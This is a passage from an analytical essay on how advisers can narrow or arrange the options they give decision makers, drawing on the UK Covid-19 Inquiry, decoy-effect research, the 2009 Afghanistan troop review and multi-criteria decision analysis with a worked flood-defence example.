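Testing every restriction takes time. When the Seventh Circuit ruled, Marion had been waiting eight years for a new water supply, a delay the judges said they regretted. The law has also changed since the two opinions. Congress amended the act in 2023. In 2025 the federal government withdrew the regulations that both courts had relied on, and the Supreme Court decided another case under the act, *Seven County*. The opinions' reasoning about purposes is still useful, but an agency or an applicant could not rely on either opinion as a guide to present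 law.

### What British scientists were asked in 2020

Opponents can challenge a published purpose, but in an emergency the limits on what advisers consider may not be written down anywhere. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has gathered evidence on the limits British advisers worked under in the pandemic. It heard 166 witnesses for its investigation of political decisions, according to its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*.

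Most scientific advice reached ministers through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a group of experts from government, universities and industry that dealt only with scientific matters and did not make policy. Heather Hallett (2025), the former judge who chairs the Inquiry, reports in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, worked with SAGE's secretariat to draw up the first list of people to invite. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint experts who were already "known".

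Leon Danon, a member of SAGE's modelling group, told the Inquiry that modellers from two London institutions dominated the group, making the advice less robust. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the group, said that its links with the behavioural scientists were "non-existent initially". Scotland's advisory group had no direct expertise in health economics or ethics.

Advisers can narrow the options in this way without realising it. People who model epidemics can readily estimate what closing schools would do, but they may not think of a policy that an economist would suggest first, such as paying infected people to stay at home. If no economist is present, nobody notices the omission. Whitty answered that inviting every possible group would have made SAGE impossibly large and left less room for debate. Hallett accepted the risk but thought that a wider range of experts might have helped to challenge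 orthodox thinking. A broad committee doesn't guarantee protection against stealth advocacy either. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, Bruce Smith remarks that Pielke recommends broad committees as a safeguard but accuses the IPCC, itself a broad committee, of stealth advocacy.

The questions also limited the answers. In the first months most of them came from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, an official body that supported the government's crisis meetings. Vallance said that the government often asked for more detail than the evidence allowed, and that modellers were overwhelmed with requests to study very specific policies. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural scientists, found some early requests "unclear or vague". Modellers use models of this kind to answer "what if" questions, such as how many people would need intensive care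 if a new rule came in next month. If nobody asks about a policy, it has no estimates unless a modeller decides to study it unprompted.

Some advisers could work on questions they had not been asked. The modelling group initiated much of its own work, and the Scottish group gave unrequested advice eight times. Its chair, Andrew Morris, called this "a strength of an independent group". In Northern Ireland, the ministers who governed together could not commission work from the local advisory group and received its findings only through the health department.

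### Guessing what politicians and the public would accept

The clearest evidence that advisers neglected an option because they expected politicians to refuse it comes from John Edmunds, an epidemiologist and a member of the modelling group. He told the Inquiry that the group was "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies in detail". He said he had not been sure that such radical measures were "politically acceptable", so the group spent less time on them in early March 2020 than it should have. The government accepted a lockdown later that month, though events in the meantime may have changed politicians' minds.

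Edmunds knew he was making a political judgement, but nothing in his evidence suggests that he preferred milder measures. He therefore differs from the adviser who hides the sea wall to get the houses raised, though a minister who looks only at the finished work can't tell the difference. The expectation that a lockdown would be unacceptable can also confirm itself. If advisers don't work out what a lockdown would achieve, ministers have less reason to consider one, and the advisers see no sign that it is acceptable.

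Hallett blamed the problem on the government's failure to state its objectives or its "red lines", the measures it would not consider. She found that advisers became conservative about which measures they modelled. A rule meant to keep the science independent was part of the cause. Edmunds said that Whitty and Vallance were "scrupulous about not reporting back" to SAGE what they heard in government. Hallett recognised that this protected the scientists from political pressure, but it also left them to guess what politicians wanted.

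From December 2020 the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE meetings, which gave members a better idea of "what could be conceivable policy". This may have saved them from studying options that had no chance of being adopted, but an official who tells scientists what is conceivable can narrow the list as effectively as a scientist who guesses. With published red lines, the decision maker sets the limits and other people can see which options they exclude.

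Advisers also had to judge what the public would tolerate, and it is harder to say who made that judgement. The phrase "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions, became notorious. Several teams in and around government were giving advice on behaviour, and Hallett cites this idea as an example of advice that lacked accountability. The scientific basis for predicting public tolerance was also weak. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the Inquiry that very few models try to predict changes in behaviour, because scientists do not understand them well enough.

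### Findings, allegations and the advisers' account

The Inquiry concluded that the failure of the UK's governments to act sooner could have led to more than 20,000 deaths (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). This finding is about delay and doesn't establish that advisers kept an option from ministers.

Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, has come close to alleging that experts did this. According to the BBC, he says that they "advised us to do almost nothing" and opposed any serious restrictions because they expected the country to reach herd immunity by September, meaning that enough people would be immune to stop the infection from spreading. He is an interested party because the Inquiry criticised him, and he declined its offer to respond to its findings before publication. An earlier report by MPs gives his claim some support. According to The Independent, the MPs wrote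 that the government at first dismissed a lockdown, partly to protect the economy and partly because SAGE members believed that suppressing the virus completely would cause a second wave later in the year.

If that belief explains why a lockdown got little attention, the scientists had a scientific reason to doubt a lockdown, which they could state and others could dispute. That is closer to shortlisting than to the silent omission Edmunds described. Both reasons may have played a part. Politicians thought the scientists opposed a lockdown, while some scientists thought the politicians would never agree to one.

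Ministers' advisers had certainly heard of the option of a lockdown. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reproduces a whiteboard from the prime minister's office in March 2020, which has a graph with a note that a lockdown would slow the spread. But the decision makers lacked detailed work on it, and an option without estimates is easy to put off when the alternatives have them.

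Whitty put less weight on the options when explaining the slow response. In oral evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he said that many people in government had not grasped what exponential growth would mean, and that the fault did not lie with any one person. His office made no speeches at the hearings, but said in a written submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that it hoped its evidence would stand on its own and that its judgements needed careful reading more than cross-examination.

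SAGE reported to government through minutes that recorded a consensus and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling group, argued that a single view gives ministers "an overly limited set of options" and pushes decisions along one route, "intended or otherwise". Similarly, leaders in the Indiana experiment did worse when more of their advisers had to agree on a proposal.

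Whitty conceded that this was a potential weakness, but said that he and Vallance also briefed the prime minister in person and tried to convey the range of opinion. Officials could also attend SAGE as observers, though Hallett could not tell whether they felt able to challenge the minutes. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended the use of consensus. He said that a prime minister who heard several scientific opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person's view. Hallett agreed that, on balance, the method had worked.

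Van-Tam's argument works for opinions about the virus, but it does not apply to options. Scientists can agree on a single estimate of how fast an infection is spreading and still give ministers five ways to respond, and the prime minister could choose among them without deciding which scientist to trust. Hallett therefore kept the consensus and recommended that advisers add a "menu of options", with advice on each, while leaving the choice to ministers. In its response, the UK government agreed that decision makers need "a range of options to consider". It would still matter who chooses the options, and whether that person has been told, or has guessed, that ministers would never order a lockdown.

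## Arranging the list around a favoured option

Hallett's menu would stop advisers from sending ministers a single proposal, but a longer menu doesn't always offer more real choice. The flooded town's adviser, who wants the houses raised, could give the council three or four options of which it could sensibly pick only one.

### Lists that look longer than they are

The adviser could put the favourite between two extremes that nobody would accept:

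- Stop all spending on flood defence, including repairs.
- Raise the houses.
- Build a barrier across the whole bay for forty times the town's annual budget.

The sea wall and the buyouts are missing, as they were when the adviser simply left them off. But a councillor who sees three options has less reason to ask whether there are others than one who sees two.

The adviser could also add a decoy, an option that is worse than the favourite in every respect. Suppose the report includes an option to raise the houses on timber posts that need replacing every few years. It scores 5 for safety, 5 for low cost and 7 for keeping residents in place, a point below raising the houses properly on each criterion. The decoy wouldn't sway a council that adds up weighted scores, because it totals 5.4 and the wall would still lead with 7.4. It can only influence councillors who compare the options by eye.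 They notice that raising the houses beats another option on every criterion, while the wall doesn't.

Near-copies of one policy lengthen a list too:

- Raise the houses by a metre.
- Raise the houses by 1.2 metres.
- Raise the houses by a metre and spread the cost over ten years.
- Spend nothing new.

An adviser who wants a policy to lose a vote can list several versions of it as separate options. Suppose five of nine councillors favour buyouts, four want to raise the houses, and the option with the most votes wins. If the report lists buyouts as one option, they win by five votes to four. If it lists voluntary sales, compulsory purchase and sale with a lease back separately, the five may split two, two and one, and raising the houses wins with four.

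Bundling means joining measures that the council could decide separately. Suppose the council thinks a new playground is worth an extra point and that closing the swimming pool would cost it 1.5 points. The adviser offers two packages:

- Raise the houses and build the playground (6.4 + 1 = 7.4).
- Build the sea wall and close the swimming pool (7.4 − 1.5 = 5.9).

The council raises the houses, although it would have rated the wall with the playground highest, at 8.4. The adviser may say that the town can't afford both the wall and the pool. That could be true, but the council would have to check.

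A bundle can also win approval for a measure that would fail by itself. Raising the houses beats no new spending by 2.4 points, so the council would still accept a package that added new offices for the adviser's department, even if the offices made it 2 points worse for the council. Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter exploits the same gap between a proposal and the status quo to get a larger budget. Some measures do belong together, as when raising houses makes little sense because the only road to them still floods.

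### Decoys and middle options in experiments

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) first demonstrated the decoy effect. An asymmetrically dominated option, or decoy, is worse than one rival but not worse than another, as the timber posts are worse than proper foundations but not worse than the wall. Adding a decoy to a list can make people more likely to choose the option that dominates it. This contradicts regularity, the basic assumption that adding an option never makes people more likely to choose one that was already there. It also contradicts the similarity hypothesis that a new option takes support mainly from the options it resembles, as happened in the split vote over buyouts. A decoy has the opposite effect because it is so plainly worse than the option it resembles that few people choose it.

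In 1989 Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor at Stanford, reported a related effect, the compromise effect, in which an option gains support when a new one puts it in the middle. Someone hesitating between spending £2 million and £5 million on flood defence may lean towards £5 million once a £9 million plan is on the list. In 1992 Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky suggested that people avoid extremes. If so, the £9 million plan can help the £5 million one without being absurd.

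Later researchers have questioned how often decoys work outside laboratories. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, traced the decoy effect to the way experimenters had described the options. It appeared when people compared products by numbers, such as a toaster oven rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. It usually disappeared when they tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph. Yang and Lynn, in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), made 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 73 lists with decoys across 23 product classes. Only 11 attempts produced it reliably, significantly fewer than they expected from the statistical power of their studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

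Huber and his co-authors replied that a decoy has little effect on people who clearly prefer one of the main options, and that people can have weak preferences among unfamiliar options. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), who quote this reply, say earlier research studied only people who were nearly indifferent. Simonson told Lee (2014), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that the effect still applies, with caveats.

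Other tests have found the effect under some conditions. Herne (1999) showed that it persists when people choose between gambles for real money. Castillo (2017) also found it in risky choices, but it was smaller than earlier work had suggested and varied a good deal from person to person. Participants gave more weight to an attribute when the options differed more widely on it, so an adviser might make a council care more about cost by adding one very expensive plan. Advisers often use charts, and *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Aviz, 2016) reports three online experiments with scatterplots. Two found good evidence of the effect and the third was inconclusive.

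There is less evidence on public policy, but it points the same way. In *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997), Herne found that both decoys and middle positions influenced choices between policies. Bateman, Munro and Poe (2008), in *Decoy Effects in Choice Experiments and Contingent Valuation*, found that a dominated option significantly changed people's choices between goods that nobody buys in a market. Belardinelli and two colleagues ran ten randomised trials on decoys and other biases, with 600 Italian public workers in total, and found that a decoy changed the workers' decisions. Holding elected office doesn't seem to protect people from biases of this general kind. In decision tasks that didn't concern decoys, serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone as other people to favour whatever the task presented as the status quo.

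A table of scores out of ten looks much more like the toaster experiment than the hotel photographs, so a policy report is a likely place for a decoy to work. But it would mostly sway councillors with no firm view. The timber posts probably wouldn't persuade a council that cares strongly about safety to give up the wall. Straw men at the ends of a list can still help the adviser without any psychological effect, because they take the place of the real rivals.

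### The second of three options

Henry Kissinger, national security adviser and secretary of state under President Nixon, described the three-option device, which people often attribute to him, as a habit of the departments that advised the president. In observations on statecraft in Time's *Special Section*, he said that a typical department, if forced to offer options, put its own preference between "two absurd alternatives as straw men", so a president who knew nothing could please his departments by always choosing the second. Kissinger had competed with those departments for Nixon's attention, so he was hardly a neutral witness.

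The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) quotes a similar description by Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts, who wrote a history of American decisions on Vietnam. They wrote that policy papers of the time offered "humiliating defeat and total war" at the extremes, with the acceptable option between them. The middle option was usually a gradual increase in troops or commitment.

Each increase looked moderate next to the alternatives, but the total became enormous. Similarly, if a town council each year rejects both demolishing a wall and raising it by three metres, and raises it by half a metre instead, the wall will be three metres higher after six years.

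### How the commanders reached 43,000

The best-known recent dispute over such a list concerned the war in Afghanistan. When General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led force there in June 2009, Robert Gates, the defence secretary, gave him 60 days to assess the war and report what he needed. President Obama had already approved 21,000 extra troops that year.

*Resourcing General McChrystal's Counterinsurgency Campaign* (Brand, 2013) gives the commanders' side. Brand was the command's historian, but until Obama had made his decision he had no access to the small team that worked out the number of troops, so he relied mostly on interviews with its members. He plainly admires McChrystal, but he also reports details that don't flatter the planners, which makes his account more useful than a simple defence.

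McChrystal told his superiors that he had arrived thinking he would not need more troops. His staff started from US military doctrine, which recommends 20 to 25 troops and police for every 1,000 civilians in a counterinsurgency, a campaign to protect the population from insurgents and win its support. Estimates of Afghanistan's population ranged from 24 to 33 million. The planners used 24 million, partly so that nobody could accuse them of choosing a high figure to get more soldiers. At 20 per 1,000, they needed 480,000 foreign and Afghan troops and police, and about 200,000 were already there.

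Nobody could send another 280,000 troops within a year. The planners therefore ranked the country's districts by their importance and by the strength of the insurgency, and assigned fewer troops to the less pressing ones. With troops allocated this way, a force of about 328,000 carried a medium risk of failure and one of about 235,000 a high risk. Even the smaller force would require about 35,000 more troops.

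They also asked the regional commanders for the minimum they could manage with, which came to four or five brigades. Separately, logistics staff estimated that only one brigade could arrive every three months, or about four in a year. Four combat brigades came to about 32,000 troops, and trainers and support units added another 11,000, for a total of 43,000. Brand writes that the two methods seemed to validate each other. The methods weren't wholly independent, since the regional staffs also helped to rank the districts, but their agreement counts against the suspicion that McChrystal picked a number and had his staff justify it.

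The planners' risk label is harder to defend. An extra 43,000 would bring the total to about 243,000, much nearer to the high-risk figure than to the medium-risk one, yet McChrystal's briefing described this option as moderate risk. Brand explains that the planners had left newly trained Afghan soldiers out of the total and judged that these soldiers would reduce the danger. They may have been right, but their judgement gave the middle option a more reassuring label than their model did.

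### Three options and a recommendation

In early August McChrystal had six options. In consultation with General David Petraeus, who headed the US command responsible for the region, he cut them to three and presented them to senior commanders on 25 September:

- 11,000 trainers and support troops, with a high risk of failure.
- The same 11,000 and four combat brigades, with a moderate risk.
- The same 11,000 and eight combat brigades, with a risk that would fall from moderate to low only after three years.

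McChrystal recommended the four brigades. Petraeus had suggested the largest option because the staff had been calling the 43,000 "fully resourced", which was misleading because their own calculation pointed to 480,000. Almost nobody involved thought that Obama could send eight brigades. Brand writes that it was not the planners' job to omit a legitimate option because of a guess about politics. By contrast, Edmunds and the British modellers gave lockdowns little attention because they doubted that politicians would accept them.

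The list was still the kind Kissinger described. Since only one brigade could arrive every three months, the four-brigade and eight-brigade plans were identical for the first year. McChrystal had 12 to 18 months to show progress, so the larger plan offered almost nothing extra in that time. Brand himself wonders whether it was worth the "sticker shock" in Washington. Even if the planners included the option for the honest reason he gives, it made the recommended figure look modest.

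Press reports differed on both ends of the list. ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* listed no extra troops as the lowest option. The Christian Science Monitor's *High end of troop request for Afghanistan* put the highest at more than 60,000, and The National Interest put it at 85,000. ABC News and The National Interest both put the recommended option at about 40,000. The Christian Science Monitor suggested that the highest number might be a straw man to help McChrystal in negotiations. Karin von Hippel, an analyst at a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that as far as she knew the military didn't do that.

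The options also differed in troop numbers but not in strategy. A Pentagon spokesman acknowledged that the request assumed a counterinsurgency campaign. Vice President Joe Biden wanted a narrower effort against terrorists, and the White House asked McChrystal's staff to examine one. They concluded that it wouldn't work. One of the planners told Brand that the narrower effort raised a question about "ways", whereas the earlier questions had been about "means".

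McChrystal openly recommended one option, and on 1 October he publicly said no when someone in London asked whether the vice president's approach would work. In Pielke's terms, that makes him an issue advocate. The charge of stealth better fits the claim that the military as a whole was offering the president a real range of choices.

### "You have given me one option"

The Los Angeles Times' *Obama, war council to review Afghanistan troop options* listed four plans for the eighth meeting of the White House review, on 11 November. One sent 40,000 more troops, another 34,000 and a third fewer than 20,000. The fourth relied on drones and special forces and would probably need two or three more brigades. Military officers told the newspaper that 34,000 would let McChrystal carry out almost all of his planned operations, and allies could supply much of the difference. The 34,000 plan was therefore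 nearly the same as the 40,000 plan.

Outside the Beltway's *Woodward* reproduces part of the journalist Bob Woodward's Washington Post account of the meeting. "You have given me one option," Obama told Gates, Petraeus and Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Mullen replied that they had tried to present a range. Obama answered that two of the options weren't close to feasible and that the other two were variations on the 40,000. After a silence Mullen conceded the point, and he later explained that he had seen no other path. Obama told aides that the military was "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted."

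Biden had worked with General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, on a "hybrid option" of 20,000 troops to hunt insurgents and train Afghan forces. According to Woodward, Mullen didn't want to take it to the president and told Cartwright, "We're not providing that." Withholding it would have been plain omission. The blog considers the commanders' attitude legitimate because they honestly saw no honourable alternative to fighting on. That would explain why they recommended only one course, but it doesn't justify keeping another from the president, who had to choose.

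In Brand's account of the same meeting, however, Obama seemed to have accepted the idea of more troops but objected that they would take too long to arrive, pointing out that 30,000 had reached Iraq in six months. Obama could have made both complaints in one meeting. Woodward and Brand both relied on participants who had a stake in how history would judge them.

The White House then had its own list, which Brand says drew on advice from McChrystal and the rest of the president's security team. The position of the 40,000 figure changed between September and the end of the review.

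| List | Smallest increase | In between | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| McChrystal's, 25 September (Brand) | 11,000 | About 43,000 | Eight brigades and 11,000 |
| For the meeting of 11 November (Los Angeles Times) | Two or three brigades | Under 20,000; 34,000 | 40,000 |
| The White House's own (Brand) | 20,000 to 25,000 | About 30,000 | About 40,000 |

McChrystal's recommendation was the moderate choice in September but the largest on offer by the end. On 1 December Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops, the middle figure on the new list, and that they would begin to come home after 18 months. He had drafted the policy himself, which O'Donnell called an unprecedented gesture in *Obama's Wars*, a review of Woodward's book. The decision was itself a bundle, but one that Obama knowingly put together, with more troops for the commanders and a withdrawal date for himself.

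This doesn't show how far the September list influenced him. He might have chosen 30,000 because it was in the middle or because he thought it was enough. He also had a political reason to stay close to his generals' advice. Rick Nelson, a former counterterrorism official, told the Los Angeles Times that a president who went against his commanders entirely would take the blame if things went badly. The new list was still limited, since even its smallest option would add at least 20,000 troops.

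### Leaders who know the device

According to The National Interest, one reason not to worry too much about such lists is that experienced leaders recognise them. Earlier in 2009 Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, had finished a review of the war and presented his own preference as the middle option. According to Woodward, everyone on the president's security team "recognized this for the stunt it was". A leader who expects the middle option to be the adviser's favourite can allow for it.

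A leader who discounts inflated requests has to know how much to discount them. In a Politico Magazine article discussed in The National Interest, Rosa Brooks described how suspicion between the White House and the military could feed on itself. A former White House official told her that if commanders need 50,000 troops and expect the president to halve every request, they will ask for 100,000. This confirms the president's suspicion. But if a commander honestly asks for 50,000, halving the request sends 25,000 troops to do a job that needs 50,000.

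Recognising the trick also doesn't supply the missing options. A town councillor who recognises the timber posts and the barrier across the bay as decoys still needs someone to mention the sea wall. Obama could see on 11 November that his four plans amounted to one, but this did not give him another option. According to Woodward, the only distinctly new alternative came from the vice president, who had found a general willing to help him develop it.

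## Ranking the options that remain

An adviser who lists every option, with no decoys or straw men, can still pick the winner by choosing the weights behind the ranking.

### Four winners from one table

Analysts call the totals used so far weighted sums. If *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ are a policy's scores for safety, low cost and keeping residents in place, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the weights, the policy's total is

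*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃

The weights add up to 1, so the totals stay on the same scale as the scores. Here are the totals for four sets of weights, with the weights in each set listed in the order safety, low cost and residents.

| Policy | Equal weights | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 6.3 | **7.4** | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Buying out homes | 5.0 | 7.0 | 4.6 | **8.8** |
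| Raising houses | **6.7** | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| No new spending | 6.0 | 4.0 | **7.6** | 2.8 |

Each policy wins once, although the twelve scores are the same every time.

The weights also determine how much a council will pay for safety. If one point on the low-cost score represents £1 million, a council that gives safety a weight of 0.6 and low cost 0.2 will pay up to £3 million for another point of safety. With equal weights, it will pay up to £1 million.

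Giving every criterion equal weight is also a judgment about how much each one matters, even though it looks neutral. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British officials, simply adding up each option's scores is a common and often subconscious mistake, because nobody has established that the criteria matter equally. In the flooded town, equal weights happen to suit an adviser who wants to raise the houses, an option that wins under only about 12 percent of all possible sets of weights. The wall wins under about 37 percent, no new spending under 35 percent and buyouts under 15 percent. These shares unrealistically treat every set of weights as equally plausible, but the adviser still gains a lot if the council accepts equal weights as the fair starting point.

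According to the same manual, rankings are often "remarkably insensitive" to weights, because options that do well on one criterion tend to do well on others. The flooded town's options are harder to rank because the two safest policies are also the two most expensive.

A small change in the weights can change which option ranks first when the totals are close. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the Green Book, the UK Treasury's handbook on appraising policies, gives an invented example with four options. Option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5 when the second criterion has a weight of 50 percent. When that weight rises to 60 percent and two others fall, C wins by 83 to 82.5. A wrong score can also change a ranking. The example appears to contain one, because C scores 40 on the first criterion in one table and 80 in the two tables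 that follow. At 40, C would have lost under both sets of weights.

Adding up the scores is also a judgement, because the sum makes sense only if the value of a point on one criterion doesn't depend on the scores for the others. In the flooded town, the option of no new spending gets 7 for keeping residents in place, but a councillor may well say that keeping people in their homes is worth little if the homes aren't safe. In such a case, the British manual advises analysts to combine or redefine the criteria, or to use a formula that multiplies some of the scores. An adviser who adds them up anyway gives the option credit that this councillor would not.

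### Whose weights

The British manual calls the question of whose preferences should count "ultimately political" and says officials should settle it openly. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a newer guide for UK civil servants, separates scoring from weighting. Subject experts score how well each option performs and express no preferences in that role, while "decision stakeholders" supply the weights. However, one person may hold both roles. The separation also depends on sound scores, and the older manual warns that experts with a stake in the outcome may shade theirs, perhaps unconsciously.

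The manual also describes how a group can agree on weights without following its loudest member. Everyone writes down a weight before any discussion. The group then sees all the weights, and the people who gave the highest and lowest explain their reasons. The decision maker, or a few people with a broad view of the problem, then set the final weight. If the group still disagrees, the analyst can continue the analysis with two or more sets of weights, since people sometimes agree on an option without agreeing on why.

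The newer guide would also change the flooded town's table, because it keeps cost out of the weighted sum. Analysts add up the benefits and then compare them with the cost. If safety and keeping residents in place count equally, the wall scores 9.0 for benefit, raising houses 7.0, buyouts 5.5 and no new spending 4.0. Raising houses is both cheaper and more beneficial than buyouts, so buyouts drop out. The council can then ask how much benefit it gets for each extra pound as it moves from no new spending to raising houses to the wall, which is a clearer question than how much weight to give cost. But the result still depends on the weights, because buyouts are no longer ruled out if safety gets more than about 64 percent of the weight.

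Published weights make it easier to notice when a decision departs from them. The US Department of Energy had an analysis that ranked five possible sites for burying nuclear waste, but it chose the sites ranked first, third and fifth for further study. Skipping the second-best site can make sense, because studying two very similar sites wastes money. Ralph Keeney, one of the analysts, therefore worked out the best combination of sites to study, and it did not include the fifth-ranked site. Congress investigated, and opponents filed 46 lawsuits. According to the British manual, the investigators supported the ranking but criticized the department's decision process.

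### Dropping a loser can change the winner

Criteria are often measured in different units, such as pounds, lives and minutes of travel. To put them on one scale, analysts commonly score the worst listed option on each criterion 0 and the best 1 (the Green Book supplement uses 0 and 100). If the flooded town's adviser does this and adds up each option's three scores, raising houses narrowly beats the wall, and buyouts come last. The adviser then removes the buyouts and repeats the calculation.

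| Policy | Total with all four policies | Total without buyouts |
|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 1.89 | **2.00** |
| Buying out homes | 1.33 | – |
| Raising houses | **1.99** | 1.68 |
| No new spending | 1.75 | 1.00 |

The wall now wins, although no facts or stated weights have changed. This is mainly because removing buyouts rescales the scores for keeping residents in place. With buyouts on the list, those scores ran from 1 to 9, so one point was worth an eighth of the scale. Without them, the scores run from 7 to 9, so one point is worth half the scale. The wall beats raising houses by one point on this criterion, 9 to 8. That lead used to add 0.125 to the wall's advantage and now adds 0.5, which is more than enough to reverse the result. In terms of the original scores, removing buyouts has raised the weight on keeping residents in place from 0.36 to 0.68.

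Analysts call this rank reversal, and a stealth advocate can exploit it. When the council used fixed scores, the adviser had to hide every policy that the council ranked above the one the adviser favoured. Now an adviser who wants the wall can get it by hiding the policy in last place, and can truthfully say that the policy came last.

A careful committee can do the same thing to itself. Suppose it repeatedly drops the weakest policy and rescores the rest until one remains. It drops buyouts first, then the policy of no new spending. With two policies left, the better one on each criterion gets 1 and the other gets 0, whatever the size of the gap. The wall beats raising houses by 2 to 1, because its one-point lead on residents counts as much as the five-point lead that raising houses has on cost.

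Rank reversal has causes other than rescaling. *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) shows that it also affects several common methods, including simple weighted addition and the Borda–Kendall method, which uses ranks instead of scores. Suppose each policy in the flooded town gets 3 points for ranking first on a criterion, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. The wall and raising houses tie on 5 points. Without buyouts, the points run from 2 to 0, and the wall wins by 4 to 3.

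### What analysts recommend

The usual remedy is swing weighting, in which the analyst asks how much it would matter to move from the worst listed option to the best on a given criterion. Otherwise people tend to weight a criterion by its name, and "safety" sounds as if it should always get a high weight. In the British manual's example, price should get a low weight if five cars on a shortlist differ by only £200, even from a buyer who cares about money, and a higher weight if they differ by £2,000.

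Swing weighting prevents the reversal in the flooded town. With buyouts on the list, scores for keeping residents in place range from 1 to 9. Without them, the range is 7 to 9, a quarter as wide, so a consistent council would give this criterion a quarter of the weight. The range of safety scores also shrinks slightly, from nine points to eight. If the council adjusts both weights to match, raising houses wins again, by 1.24 to 1.14, the same margin as before.

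This also settles an apparent disagreement between two sources. According to the British manual, the ranking should be the same whether the ends of the scale come from the listed options or from a wider range. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns that the ranking depends on the scale if the weights stay constant. Both are right, because the manual assumes that the weights are adjusted when the scale changes. The error therefore comes from rescaling the scores but keeping the original weights. The Government Analysis Function describes weighting by name as a frequent mistake among inexperienced analysts, and the Green Book supplement rules out "simple scoring and weighting".

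A council can also keep the original scale so that the existing weights still apply. The ends stay the same after an option is removed, and a new option can score below 0 or above 100.

Researchers have argued about rank reversal for four decades, mostly over the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method in which people compare options two at a time. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviewed 130 articles on the subject, 99 of them about this method. In its original form, the options' priorities on each criterion add up to 1, so each new option takes a share from all the others. In 1983, Belton and Gear showed that this could reverse rankings and proposed dividing by the highest priority instead of the sum. Thomas Saaty, who devised the method, and a colleague replied that this version could produce reversals too. Belton and Gear answered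 that the two had misread them, because they meant the criteria's weights to change as well.

In the flooded town, dividing each score by the best one on its criterion does keep the option of raising houses in first place, by 2.09 to 2.00 with buyouts on the list and by 2.16 to 2.10 without them. The gap narrows because buyouts had the highest safety score, so removing them changed the divisor. To avoid this, *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings* proposes keeping the best option from the original list as the standard for later comparisons.

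Other researchers would multiply the scores instead of adding them. Dividing every safety score by the same number then divides every product by that number, so the ranking stays the same. But multiplying penalizes a low score more heavily than adding does. The wall's product is only 9 × 1 × 9 = 81 because it scores 1 for cost, while raising houses gets 6 × 6 × 8 = 288. A council that thinks great safety can make up for great expense should not accept that formula just because its rankings are stable.

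Saaty and some of his colleagues thought that reversals could be legitimate, and one of them, Luis Vargas, regarded them as an acceptable feature of human behaviour. The decoy experiments suggest that he had a fair point about people, and decision makers do sometimes learn something from a new option. If the surveyors who value homes for the buyouts discover that many foundations are too weak to raise, the council should reconsider raising houses. In that case a score changes and the adviser can say why, whereas in the flooded town the only change was in which options the list's author chose to include.

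The British manual gives an example of how a shortlist can leave out the best option for the person choosing. A family choosing a toaster starts with 23 models in a consumer magazine and cuts them to the magazine's six best buys. The father adds a seventh, which the magazine had left off its list because it had too many drawbacks. When the family scores all seven, his addition gets 70 points out of 100 and the best of the other six gets 61. The magazine had reasonably given the drawbacks more weight than this family did.

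The same thing can happen to a public policy at an early stage. The Green Book supplement allows multi-criteria ranking only to cut a long list of options to a short one. Officials must then compare the remaining options using cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. An option that ranks badly because of a doubtful weight may never reach this more thorough comparison.

### Voting in stages

Groups often vote instead of assigning weights, and then the order of the votes can decide the outcome. In the simplest case, three councillors rank three policies. One ranks the wall first, then raising houses, then buyouts. Another ranks raising houses first, then buyouts, then the wall. The third ranks buyouts first, then the wall, then raising houses. The wall beats raising houses by two votes to one, raising houses beats buyouts, and buyouts beat the wall. If the chair puts two policies to a vote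 and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins.

A chair can sometimes change the result even when one policy would beat every other. Suppose nine councillors use the weights from the earlier table. Three care most about safety (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), three care most about cost (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and three weight the criteria equally. Raising houses would win any direct vote by six to three. But the chair could first ask whether the town should leave private houses as they are (a wall or no new spending) or do something about them (raising them or buying them out). If the councillors vote for the group that contains their favourite, those who want the wall and those who want no new spending together win by six to three. The council then chooses the wall over no new spending, also by six to three.

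| Question in the first vote | Policies that survive | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Leave private houses as they are, or do something about them? | Wall, no new spending | Wall |
| Protect homes where they stand, or not? | Wall, raising houses | Raising houses |

Both questions sound reasonable. The chair needs to know roughly what the councillors want, but doesn't have to hide a policy or misstate a score.

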